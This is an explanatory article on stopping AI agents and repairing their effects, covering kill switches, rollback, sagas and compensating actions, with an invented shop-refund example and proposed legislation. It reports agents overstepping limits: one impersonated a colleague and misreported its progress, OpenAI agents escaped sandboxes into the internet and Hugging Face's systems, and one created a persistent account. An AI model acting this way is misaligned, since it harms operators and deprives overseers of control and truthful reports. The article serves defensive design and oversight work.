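# Rollback and recovery after an AI agent has acted, and the limits of stopping the agent

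## Agents, actions and effects: what has to be repaired after a mistake

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and credentials that let it act as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers, move money, edit databases and change live computer systems. An effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a sent email, a payment or a deleted record. Effects remain after the agent stops, so switching off a faulty agent doesn't repair its mistakes. People who build and operate agents disagree about whether to focus on stopping agents faster, undoing what they did, or holding back actions that can't be undone.

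### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it takes. When the model outputs a request to use one of them, such as to refund €45 on a certain order, ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses the updated conversation to produce its next request. This loop repeats until the model produces an output without a tool request or the run hits a limit.

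The payment company accepts the refund because the software presents a credential, a token proving that the request comes from the shop. The model doesn't need to see this credential. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps credentials for outside services in a vault, and a separate program fetches the right one and makes the call. An earlier design kept credentials in the same container as the code the model wrote. An attacker who tricked the model into reading them could have started new, unrestricted sessions.

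Every action passes through software at the moment it takes effect, and that software can log the action, enforce a spending limit or refuse the request. For a few tools, such as web search, the software runs on Anthropic's servers, and the operation has usually finished before the developer's own program receives any notice of it. Breaking the loop prevents the next request, but earlier ones have already gone to the bank or the mail server.

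### Ten minutes at a shop

In this invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle returns. The agent misreads a clause in the returns policy about one recalled product as covering everything the shop sells, and acts on that misreading for 10 minutes. It issues 6 refunds a minute at €45 each, for a total of 60 refunds and €2,700, and sends 60 emails to tell the customers. It deletes 1,200 customer records that it takes for closed cases. It also creates an hourly job on the shop's scheduler to look for more orders to refund, and gives a list of older orders to a second agent, which works under its own credential. Then an employee notices and cancels the run.

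| What the agent did | Where the effect lies | After the employee cancels the run |
|---|---|---|
| Issued 60 refunds of €45 | Customers' bank accounts | Customers still have the €2,700 |
| Sent 60 emails | Customers' inboxes | The emails are still there, some already read |
| Deleted 1,200 customer records | The shop's database | The records are still missing |
| Created an hourly job | The shop's scheduler | The job will run at the next full hour |
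| Handed over a list of orders | The second agent | The second agent is still working |

When the employee stopped the agent, nothing in the right-hand column changed. The stop helped only by preventing further actions. At that pace, each further minute would have added €270 in wrong refunds, so stopping after five minutes instead of ten would have left a total of €1,350 instead of €2,700. The job and the second agent in the last two rows can also keep producing new refunds after the first agent is switched off.

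### Three kinds of state

A mistake like the shop's affects three kinds of state (the condition of a system at a given moment). The first is the agent's own state, which consists of its context (the text that the model receives with each request), its stored memory and its plan. The second belongs to the operator, the business that runs the agent, and consists of files, databases, permissions and schedules. The third is the state of the outside world, which includes the people who received the emails, their banks and other firms.

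The agent's own state is the easiest to restore. Anthropic keeps a log of each session outside the loop, so that when a loop crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. Restoring this state repairs nothing else. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, points out that correcting the information in an agent's context does not restore an environment that its earlier actions altered. It also notes that claims left in the context may be out of date once somebody has restored the environment. If the employee explains the recall clause to the shop's agent, the agent will have the right reading, but the database will still lack 1,200 records. If the shop restores the database and leaves the context alone, the agent will continue as though the records were gone.

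*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a recorded run in which the lasting damage was small and easy to miss. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

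Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate another 95 failed runs, and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Nearly all of these runs came from question-answering tests, where an agent seldom changes anything outside itself, so the figures mostly concern unfinished tasks and don't measure how often a reset leaves a payment or a deletion in place. Still, a reset would often not have been enough, even with little outside the agent to repair.

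An operator can restore its own systems if something recorded their earlier state, but that record can be incomplete even on a single computer. Claude Code, a programming agent, saves snapshots of files so that its user can rewind a session. According to Anthropic, rewinding restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files that it changed or deleted with shell commands. It also usually does not undo edits by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts.

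Repair outside the operator's systems depends on other people. Even Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a "rewind" feature for changes made by agents, acknowledged to the trade publication IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*).

These kinds of state overlap somewhat. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, counts credentials, task lists and scheduled triggers as part of an agent's lasting state because they all shape what it does next. On that view, the shop's hourly job is a part of the agent that remains after the agent is stopped. For repair, though, who can reach the job matters more, and the shop can delete it without asking anybody.

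### Stopping, rolling back, compensating, recovering

A stop is any measure that ends an agent's ability to act, from cancelling one run to revoking all its credentials. A kill switch is a control built for this purpose. The shop's employee used about the narrowest stop possible. Containment is broader than a stop and means keeping the incident from growing. Here it would include deleting the hourly job and cancelling the second agent's work.

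Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. The shop can restore the 1,200 records from a backup if it has one from shortly before the run. However, Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes others have made since. If the shop restores its whole database an hour later, it loses that hour's orders. It also loses the entries for the 60 refunds, although the customers still have the money. Those orders then look unrefunded, and the shop may refund them again. Copying back only the missing records avoids both problems.

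When rollback cannot reverse an effect, the remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a founding paper on databases, gives the example of an underpaid worker, whose original payment stays on record while a further transaction pays the difference. The paper sorts actions by whether they need to be undone and whether they can be. Work on temporary files needs no undoing. Ordinary database changes can be undone, and must be if their transaction fails before it is final. "Real" actions, such as a machine handing out cash, cannot be undone.

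Gray's automatic undo works only until a transaction commits, that is, becomes final. An agent's tool calls usually commit one at a time, so by the time anybody at the shop notices a pattern, all 60 refunds are final and only further actions can alter their effects. The shop can send a corrective email and ask for its €45 back. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, an early database paper, such compensating actions guarantee only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake, because they are meant to leave later work by others intact. Compensation can also fail, as Microsoft stresses, and then somebody has to step in by hand. A customer may have spent the money, or may reasonably distrust a second email from a shop whose first one was wrong.

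An action is irreversible if neither rollback nor the operator acting alone can remove its effect. The emails are irreversible, and so are the refunds once the money has arrived, because getting it back requires the customer's consent or the bank's help.

Recovery is all the work of bringing systems and affected people to an acceptable condition, by rollback, compensating actions and manual repair. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, separates responding to an incident from recovering, which it defines as restoring the affected assets and operations. The guidance covers cybersecurity incidents, so it fits only loosely here, where the agent was using credentials the shop had given it, but the distinction still applies. At the shop, recovery means that the records are restored, the job is gone,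 the customers know where they stand, and somebody has either collected the €2,700 or written it off.

### Three views of where to put the effort

The argument for stopping the agent first is that damage grows with time, and a fast stop doesn't require understanding what went wrong. Someone must have the authority to stop it, so NIST recommends that an organisation's policy specify in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down its technology.

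Another approach is to let the agent work and reverse its mistakes afterwards. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on the saga, a database technique that breaks a long job into small transactions and pairs each one with an operation that offsets it. Programmers could in principle write this recovery code for every agent, but the paper argues that such code is complex and error-prone, and proposes that the surrounding software provide it instead.

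Both approaches have trouble with the 60 emails, but holding actions back before they take effect can help. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that operators classify actions beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones. Microsoft similarly advises placing irreversible steps after all the critical checks in business software generally. The returns agent could have prepared its refunds and emails and then waited for a person to approve them. This would delay every refund, including the correct ones.

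A shop can both stop an agent and roll back its actions, and the dispute is about which to rely on. The choice depends largely on what remains after the agent is stopped. An agent that only drafts text leaves almost nothing, while the returns agent left five kinds of effect, two of them still active. The choice also depends on how much can be undone in practice. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they coded offer any rollback mechanism. They don't claim their collection is complete, and research papers are a poor guide to what companies have installed, but so few examples give little reason to think rollback is a mature technique.

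There is also no agreement on who should do the repair. The agent's log shows what it did, and software can work through 1,200 records faster than a person. However, in *Remediation*, an essay prompted by two agents that deleted data in July 2025, the software engineer Jack Vanlightly argues that an agent whose picture of the world no longer matches the facts may do more harm by trying to fix things. The shop's agent still misreads the recall clause, so if it were left to repair its own work, it might well conclude that the refunds were correct.

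Repair depends on what the operator prepared beforehand. Vanlightly recommends checking, before the agent runs, whether anyone can undo each potentially damaging action. He also recommends keeping logs and protected backups, because reversal may be impossible without them. Some chances to undo an action also expire, for example when a system deletes its old backups. If the shop has no copy of the 1,200 records and no list of whose they were, it can't even write to those customers to ask for their details again.

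## The case for stopping the agent first, and what a stop leaves in place

Most of the harm at the shop came from repetition. A single wrong refund costs €45, but the agent issued another one every ten seconds until an employee cancelled the run. The case for putting a fast stop before everything else starts from this speed. When an agent does harm at a steady rate,

loss = rate × time to stop.

If the employee had stopped the returns agent after 2 minutes instead of 10, it would have issued 12 refunds, worth €540, instead of 60. Stopping it sooner would have saved €2,160, and the employee wouldn't have needed to know about the recall clause. But rollback and compensation can't begin until somebody has worked out what the agent did.

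### Where the time goes

The time to stop includes noticing the problem, deciding to act and getting the stop to work. In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, most of that time passed after the problem had been noticed. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in a training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, got past a weak spot in the network filter and began querying a chatbot on the internet. Monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first query got through, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop by itself, but it didn't, and staff had to end it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. At the returns agent's pace, the 12 minutes before the alert would have meant 72 wrong refunds, and the two and a half hours after it another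 900, worth €40,500, so faster detection would have made little difference.

Often nobody stops the system at all. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that remained after screening, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it, while in cases of informational or economic harm the gap was mostly legal or institutional. The incidents cover all kinds of AI harm, so 80% is not an estimate for agents, but it does suggest that calls for better stops address a real problem.

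The formula assumes a steady rate, and not all harm accumulates that way. If the returns agent removed the 1,200 customer records with one command, a stop would have saved all of them or none, depending on whether it came before the command. Some effects also happen too quickly for a person to prevent. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), Sajjad Khan's study of stop controls in agent frameworks (the software libraries developers use to build agents), describes an agent that requests two actions at once, one of which needs a person's approval. The framework pauses for approval, but the other action finishes within the same step, before the person can answer. All four framework designs that offered such an approval step had this fault.

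### How much to stop

An operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent, a credential or a whole account. If the shop blocks one request, the software refuses one refund and the loop carries on to the next. The employee ended the session, but a new session with the same returns policy might well repeat the misreading. Disabling the agent prevents new sessions too. Revoking its credential works outside the agent's own software, because the payment company then refuses every new request that carries the credential, whichever program sends it. Suspending the account stops all the shop's agents, including any answering delivery questions correctly.

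MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that is built on these levels. MuleSoft says it can stop one request, one session, one agent instance or an entire tenant (everything a customer runs on the platform). Once an operator quarantines an agent, all the system's proxies (the relays between agents and models) block its traffic, and neighbouring agents reject its requests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* adds that the product blocks the credentials the agent needs. Every intervention leaves a tamper-evident record of who stopped what, and when. These are the seller's claims, and MuleSoft's announcement gives no test results for them.

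The product also has a Restore command, which returns the agent to its state before the freeze. MuleSoft promises this "without manual data repair", which can be true only of the agent's own state. MuleSoft argues more convincingly that operators put off using an emergency stop while the signal is ambiguous, and small incidents grow in the meantime. If a mistaken stop causes only a few seconds of downtime, it makes sense to stop the agent on suspicion.

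An operator without a narrow stop has to use a broad one. Perez writes that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Common tools for building agents also lack some of the levels. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage that spreads through groups of agents, compares what several of them offer. CrewAI, a framework, has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations. A2A, a protocol agents use to hand each other tasks, lets an operator cancel one task but not all of them at once, so the operator must list the tasks and cancel them one by one while each minute costs €270.

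*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graduated controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. The formula applies to throttling as well as stopping. If the shop slowed its agent to one refund a minute at the first sign of trouble, someone could investigate for 10 minutes while the agent issued 10 refunds, fewer than it issues in 2 minutes at full speed.

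### Immediate and graceful stops

An immediate stop interrupts the agent even if it is mid-task. A graceful stop blocks new work but lets the agent finish its current task.

Suppose the returns agent handles each return in a fixed order: it asks the payment company to send €45, marks the order as refunded in the shop's database, and emails the customer. The employee presses an immediate stop after the payment company has accepted the refund but before the agent has updated the order. The customer receives €45, but the shop's database still shows the return as open. The next morning a colleague works through the open returns and refunds the order again, so the customer now has €90. To find the first payment, the shop has to compare its orders with the payment company's list.

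A graceful stop would have avoided this, at worst letting one more wrong refund go out with a correct entry in the database. But if an agent is halfway through deleting customer records, a graceful stop could do more harm, because finishing its current task might mean deleting the rest. MuleSoft advises its customers to decide beforehand what a soft and a hard stop mean for each critical agent, and to practise both the stop and the restore on an agent that isn't in live use. That seems right whatever product they buy, because an employee watching refunds go out has no time to study the order in which the agent does things.

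The software may not stop the agent in the way the operator chose. *Airlock* lists AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, as able to cancel a run or end it after the current turn. Cancelling interrupts asynchronous tools, which let the program do other things while they run, but synchronous tools, which make the program wait, still finish. *Stop Means Stop* found that the same tool could cancel cleanly in one setting and keep running in another. Asynchronous code stopped under asyncio, Python's standard system for such code. The equivalent tool on a separate worker thread kept running and took effect, and so did asynchronous code under Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. For the shop, a call that keeps running after its program has stopped causes the same problem as the unrecorded refund, because nothing is left to write the result into the database.

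Restarting can add to the damage. CrewAI's replay function reruns every task from a chosen point onward. If some of those tasks sent refunds before the stop, the shop would need to find out which ones before using replay.

### Deadlines and legal duties

OpenAI changed its rules for stopping agents after its own agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the plan in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI pages staff about the most severe alerts, and they have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Previously, they could keep investigating while the agents ran. OpenAI eventually wants severe issues to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. As a step toward this, its technical report on the incident describes a system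 in development that would end an evaluation if the paged staff don't respond within a short period.

Thirty minutes suits a company judging whether a research model is misbehaving, but it would be far too long for the returns agent, which issues 180 refunds worth €8,100 in that time. An automatic stop avoids the wait but also halts correct work on every false alarm, so its value depends on how often the monitor is wrong and how much harm an unnecessary pause does.

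OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. Thirty-five seconds is long enough for three or four refunds, and it doesn't include the time people take to decide. Halting automatically on failure is a sensible default that other software lacks. In CrewAI, a tool call can go ahead after some errors in the check that runs before it.

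Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act already requires that high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to the Act's main safety duties, can be stopped. A shop's returns agent would not normally be among them. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and markets it under its own name, must design it so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

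Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may stop the system, when they may do so or what counts as a safe state. The last point matters most for an agent. On a narrow reading, the returns agent is in a safe state as soon as it stops acting, even if it has just left a refund unrecorded. A broader reading would also require it to leave no sequence half done, which in practice favours a graceful stop. Stopping the agent doesn't recover the €2,700 under either reading. Perez reviewed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found seven with binding stop requirements and none with a complete account of what operators must preserve after a stop or when they may resume.

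A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is aimed at much larger systems. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, the computation by which a model produces its output;
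- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as throttling a system or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. After a covered incident, it could order a company to act. These incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control over a system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

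If the government ordered a company to stop inference on a model, the order would affect every agent running on that model, not just those on one account. Agents that were working properly would stop too, and some would stop after making a payment but before recording it. The bill would require the department to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it contains no comparable protection for ordinary businesses. It also wouldn't require anyone to reverse what the system had already done.

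Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the U.S. Congress lists it as H.R. 9917. By late October it had 12 cosponsors from both parties and had received no roll-call votes, according to the *AI Kill Switch Act* entry on the bill tracker PRIA. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress begins in January, when unpassed bills lapse. A Senate bill that would leave the companies in control of the kill switch has also stalled. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.

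### What a stop leaves in place

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as paying the refunds, and supporters of better stops accept this. The Singapore document makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects.

Requests that another service has already accepted are easier to overlook. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and gets a success response, revokes the credential that started it, and sees the local process exit. All three signals are accurate, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker on another machine can still pick it up and make the reservation take effect. At the shop, the equivalent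 is a refund that the payment company has accepted but not yet paid out. The company checked the credential when it took the request, and it may not check again before it sends the money.

Zhu and Wang tested this on a simulated system. A scheduled late effect still went through in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the operator also withdrew its authority centrally. In two further runs, the receiving end had a fence, which is a check at the point where the effect would take place, and the fence blocked the effect. Zhu and Wang designed the suite's 17 cases around their own protocol, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often real services behave this way. A2A's rules also require only an attempt at cancellation.

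Scheduled jobs don't need a queue or a running agent. If an employee cancels the returns agent's run at 14:50, the hourly job may still lead to new refunds at 15:00.

Credentials and accounts an agent creates can also outlast it. If the returns agent had opened a second account with the payment company, revoking its original credential might not close that account. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, one of OpenAI's agents created a persistent user account on an internal server, and responders discovered the account in July. Somebody has to search for such accounts, and the search is much shorter if the operator's logs record every credential the agent created.

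A stop can also destroy information that responders need. The running process may hold the only copy of the text the model was working from, its plan and its temporary files. The shop needs these to learn which orders the agent had handled and what it was about to do. Ending the process can erase all of this, but pausing it does not. A session log stored elsewhere, like the one Anthropic keeps, also preserves this information, and AutoGen can save an agent's state and load it again. The preservation duty in the AI Kill Switch Act would be of limited help here because it covers the model company's weights and telemetry, while the shop's list of half-finished returns might exist only in the shop's own systems.

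### Parent agents and their children

The best-known criticism of kill switches for agents is that stopping an agent does not stop the work it has delegated. The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published a profile that extends NIST's framework for managing AI risk to agents. It recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, with manual shutdown as a last resort. *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, an essay from Stanford Law School, objects that this treats an agent as a single entity. By the time an agent is shut down, the essay argues, it may have handed tasks to others, given out keys and started parallel work.

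The criticism is correct about the stop that the shop's employee used, since the second agent kept working. *Airlock* found the same weakness in the frameworks it compared. Apart from stopping everything, their controls act on one call, message, task, run or connection at a time, and none can trace which other agents have used a bad result.

It is less convincing as a claim about stops in general. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal control of AI agents, describes a form of revocation that invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents further down the chain. If the shop gave each sub-agent a credential derived from its parent's, one revocation would prevent the parent and all its sub-agents from making new authorised requests. The second agent escaped the stop because the shop had given it a credential of its own, which was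 a design choice. The table compares three widths of stop for the same incident.

| Left by the returns agent | Cancel the run | Revoke its credential and all derived ones | Suspend all the shop's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid refunds, sent emails, deleted records | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Refund accepted but not yet paid out | May still go out | May still go out | May still go out |
| Refund paid but not recorded | Stays unrecorded | Stays unrecorded | Stays unrecorded |
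| Hourly job | Runs | Blocked if it uses one of these credentials | Runs unless the suspension covers the scheduler |
| Second agent with its own credential | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops |

Revoking everything down the chain would also end any legitimate work the second agent may be doing for another department. Zhu and Wang propose recording whose authority each piece of work depends on. The operator can then withdraw one source of authority, and work that relied on it continues only if another current source is sufficient by itself. This is more precise than cutting off every descendant, but it requires the shop to have kept those records from the start.

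The Stanford Law School essay also proposes layered controls: a kill switch that saves the agent's state, rollback and quarantine, protection for messages between agents, and a cap on how often an agent acts and how much it spends. It therefore objects to relying on a single switch, not to having one. The controls come from the author's catalogue of 48, and the essay reports no tests of them. The cap is the easiest to assess because it works without anyone finding the agents that the first agent delegated to. If the returns agent and everything it delegates to share a limit of €500 a day, wrong refunds can't exceed that amount, even if nobody notices the second agent until the evening.

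Even after thorough revocation, the shop may still not know whether everything has stopped. Suppose the agent sent work to an outside service that neither shows its pending work nor lets the shop block it. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can then tell from outside whether the stop is complete, because the shop receives the same signals whether the service holds nothing or holds one delayed refund. Any checker that could declare the stop complete when nothing is pending would also declare it complete when a refund is waiting. Their protocol therefore allows the verdict "indeterminate", which no timeout can change to success. The shop can inspect its own scheduler and ask the payment company for a list of pending refunds, but if a service offers no such list, the shop has to allow for more effects after the stop.

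## The case for undoing actions afterwards, and where undo fails

When the employee stops the returns agent, customers still have the €2,700 and the database still lacks 1,200 records. Supporters of undo expect some mistakes to get past every check, so they want a way to reverse each action in place before the agent takes it. If a shop can reliably reverse what its agent does, nobody has to approve every refund in advance. The need seems common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) cites a business survey from the same year in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

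### Checking results instead of approving steps

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose "post-facto validation" for agents built on language models, in which the software carries out an action and a person then judges the result. Normally, a person reads what the model proposes, such as a command or a piece of code, and approves it before it runs. They object that code is notoriously hard to understand by reading it. For example, a person may be unable to tell from a script which customers it will refund, but can easily read a list of the customers it has refunded.

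Some invented figures show when this saves work. Suppose the shop's staff need 2 minutes to check a refund before it goes out, but only 30 seconds to check it afterwards in a finished list. Reversing a wrong refund takes 20 minutes. For 100 refunds, approval in advance takes 200 minutes. Checking afterwards takes 50 minutes plus 20 for each mistake, so with two mistakes it takes 90. The two methods take the same time at 7.5 mistakes per 100 refunds. If some customers keep the money, approval becomes the better choice at a lower error rate.

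An average error rate doesn't show whether an agent's errors are clustered, though. The returns agent might issue thousands of correct refunds and then get 60 in a row wrong because of one misreading. Staff who check the list once an hour could find 360 wrong refunds. Checking afterwards therefore requires a limit on how much the agent may do between checks. Patil and colleagues suggest something similar, but their reason is that storing every earlier version of a system is expensive. They propose grouping related actions and saving the state only at set points, so that an operator can reverse a group as a whole.

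Patil and colleagues accept that some actions can't be undone, and that many applications can't tolerate running actions unchecked. Where undo is missing, they propose damage confinement, which means limiting the agent's permissions so that the worst result is one the user can bear. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza, which could go to the wrong address, but not access a bank account. Undo also depends on access. Whoever runs a database can restore it, but a Gmail user has only the functions that Gmail offers. Their workaround is for the agent's software to copy an email before deleting it.

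### Undo that outside parties accept

Most of what the shop lost is now with its customers and their banks, so the shop can recover it only if they cooperate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes arranging such cooperation in advance. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down posts. The paper proposes extending these arrangements to more services and making reversals easier to request. Two users could also agree that a deal between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. If malicious instructions spread between agents in messages, the channel's operator could withdraw those messages before more agents read them.

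Suppose the shop's payment company agreed to keep every refund issued by an agent reversible for 24 hours. If staff noticed the mistake the same day, the shop could take back the whole €2,700 without asking 60 customers. But customers with correct refunds would also have to wait a day to be sure they could keep the money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts resistance to reversibility for a similar reason, since online merchants can't predict demand if orders may be reversed at varying rates. It suggests governments could intervene where the benefits are larger, and points to the US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges.

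Easy reversal could also make people careless. A shop that can count on the payment company to take back wrong refunds has less reason to supervise its agent, and the payment company bears the cost. The paper proposes adding insurance terms, such as a premium or a deductible (the part of each loss that the user pays). With a deductible of €5 per refund, the 60 refunds the agent made in ten minutes would have cost the shop €300 even after a complete reversal. These terms can't help with physical harm, for example from a robot, which the paper says calls for prevention or compensation.

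### Saving enough to go back

The shop can repair its own systems without anyone's agreement, but it needs a record of their earlier state. The simplest record is a snapshot, a copy of a system at one moment. If the shop takes a snapshot every night at 02:00 and the agent starts deleting records at 14:40, the latest snapshot lacks everything that changed in between, including customers who registered that morning.

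Tools for agents take snapshots more often, but they differ in what they save. Wu and colleagues compared five of them. The frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's messages and progress but not the files it works on. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a programming agent, save project files. E2B, a service that runs agents on isolated machines, can save a whole machine, including its running programs. None of the five can restore an outside service.

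By default, Hermes also keeps at most 20 snapshots per project, so its recovery window, the time after an action during which it can still be reversed, gets shorter as the agent changes more files. The default settings also exclude files larger than 10 MB from snapshots.

Versioned storage keeps the old value whenever a program writes a new one. Suppose the agent changes a customer's delivery address, replacing version 7 of the record with version 8. An employee then corrects the phone number, which creates version 9. Restoring version 7 would erase the employee's correction. To avoid this, the undo program can check that version 8 is still current before restoring version 7, and refer the case to a person if it isn't.

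With soft deletion, a delete command only marks a record as deleted and hides it from users. The data stays until a separate job removes it for good, perhaps after 30 days. If the returns agent had only this kind of delete command, the shop could clear the marks and recover all 1,200 records, including those of customers who registered that morning. The protection fails if the agent can also run the removal job.

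These copies preserve data but don't show what the agent did elsewhere. To track that, the shop needs an action log with the tool, inputs, result and time of each call. The software should write each entry before it sends the request. If it crashes during a refund, the log still contains a pending entry, and the shop knows which payment to look up.

### A saga for one return

Refunds and emails have no earlier version to restore. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for database jobs that run too long to keep every step open until the end. In a saga, if step 4 fails, the system compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. Suppose the returns agent handles one order in three steps, then runs a check as the fourth step and finds that the product was never recalled.

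| Step | What the log must contain | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund €45 | The payment's reference number | Ask the customer to return €45 | A loss of €45 if the customer refuses |
| 2. Send an email | The text and the order it concerns | Send a correction | Two emails in the customer's inbox |
| 3. Delete the customer's record | A copy of the record | Put the copy back | Nothing, if nobody needed the record in the meantime |

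The customer's email address is in the deleted record, so the shop has to restore the record before it can send the correction. The correction explains the mistake, so it should arrive before the request for money. Later steps often rely on earlier ones, so undoing them in reverse order avoids removing something that a remaining step still needs.

Only the record is fully restored. The email and the completed refund are "real" actions in Gray's sense. If the shop runs this saga for all 60 orders and 40 customers each return their €45, the shop is still €900 short, even though every compensating action ran as planned.

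Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, a software company's guide for developers, shows the same pattern in an agent that books trips. Each booking tool adds its cancellation to a list before it makes the booking, so the agent can still cancel if the hotel accepts the booking but its reply never arrives. The cancellation may run twice, or run for a booking that doesn't exist. Restate therefore tells developers to write compensating actions that are safe to repeat and can handle a missing booking.

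In that example, the undo starts when a tool reports an error that retrying can't fix. The returns agent's tools reported no such error. The payment company accepted all 60 refunds, the emails arrived, and the database deleted the records as instructed. A saga would have had the right compensating actions ready, but nothing would have triggered them until somebody recognised that the refunds were wrong. Undoing an agent's actions therefore depends on detecting the mistake, just as much as stopping the agent does.

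### Software that works out the undo

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so programmers can't write a saga for every possible sequence in advance. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, deals with this by planning first. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, a language model drafts a plan, a person approves it, and a model turns it into a program with a compensating action for each step. If something unplanned happens, SagaLLM has to plan again.

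STRATUS, also from 2025, uses agents to repair faults in cloud services and can undo those repairs. It treats a group of repair commands as one transaction. If the service is worse afterwards, STRATUS reverses the commands before trying something else. This suits settings where software can measure whether things got worse, but a customer's trust in a shop is harder to measure.

RAC leaves planning to the agent and places a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer works as follows:

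1. It enters each tool call in a log as pending, runs it, and marks it as completed or failed.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, it tries again, waiting between attempts.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job, and tries that.
4. If the alternative also fails, it works out from the log which calls depended on which. It then puts them in an order that reverses each call before the calls it relied on.
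5. For each call, it finds the compensating tool, takes the inputs from the log, such as a booking number, and runs it.
6. It adds a report of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, so that the model continues with accurate information.

If the returns agent created a postage label and then booked a courier using the label's number, the layer would cancel the courier before voiding the label. The layer finds which tools reverse which in the developer's settings or the tools' own descriptions, and uses a language model if neither specifies this. Developers can also write prompts to check for mistakes in calls that ran without an error, which is the kind of check the returns agent needed.

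Perera and colleagues, who developed RAC, tested it against SagaLLM and two simpler agents, one of which had instructions to recover from failures. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code first, so they compared RAC with their repaired version. Most tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each agent attempted each task three times.

One set of tests simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. RAC succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99% of runs, about the same as SagaLLM, while a plain agent succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%. But a run also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left no side effects. In the phone company tests, RAC finished 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%.

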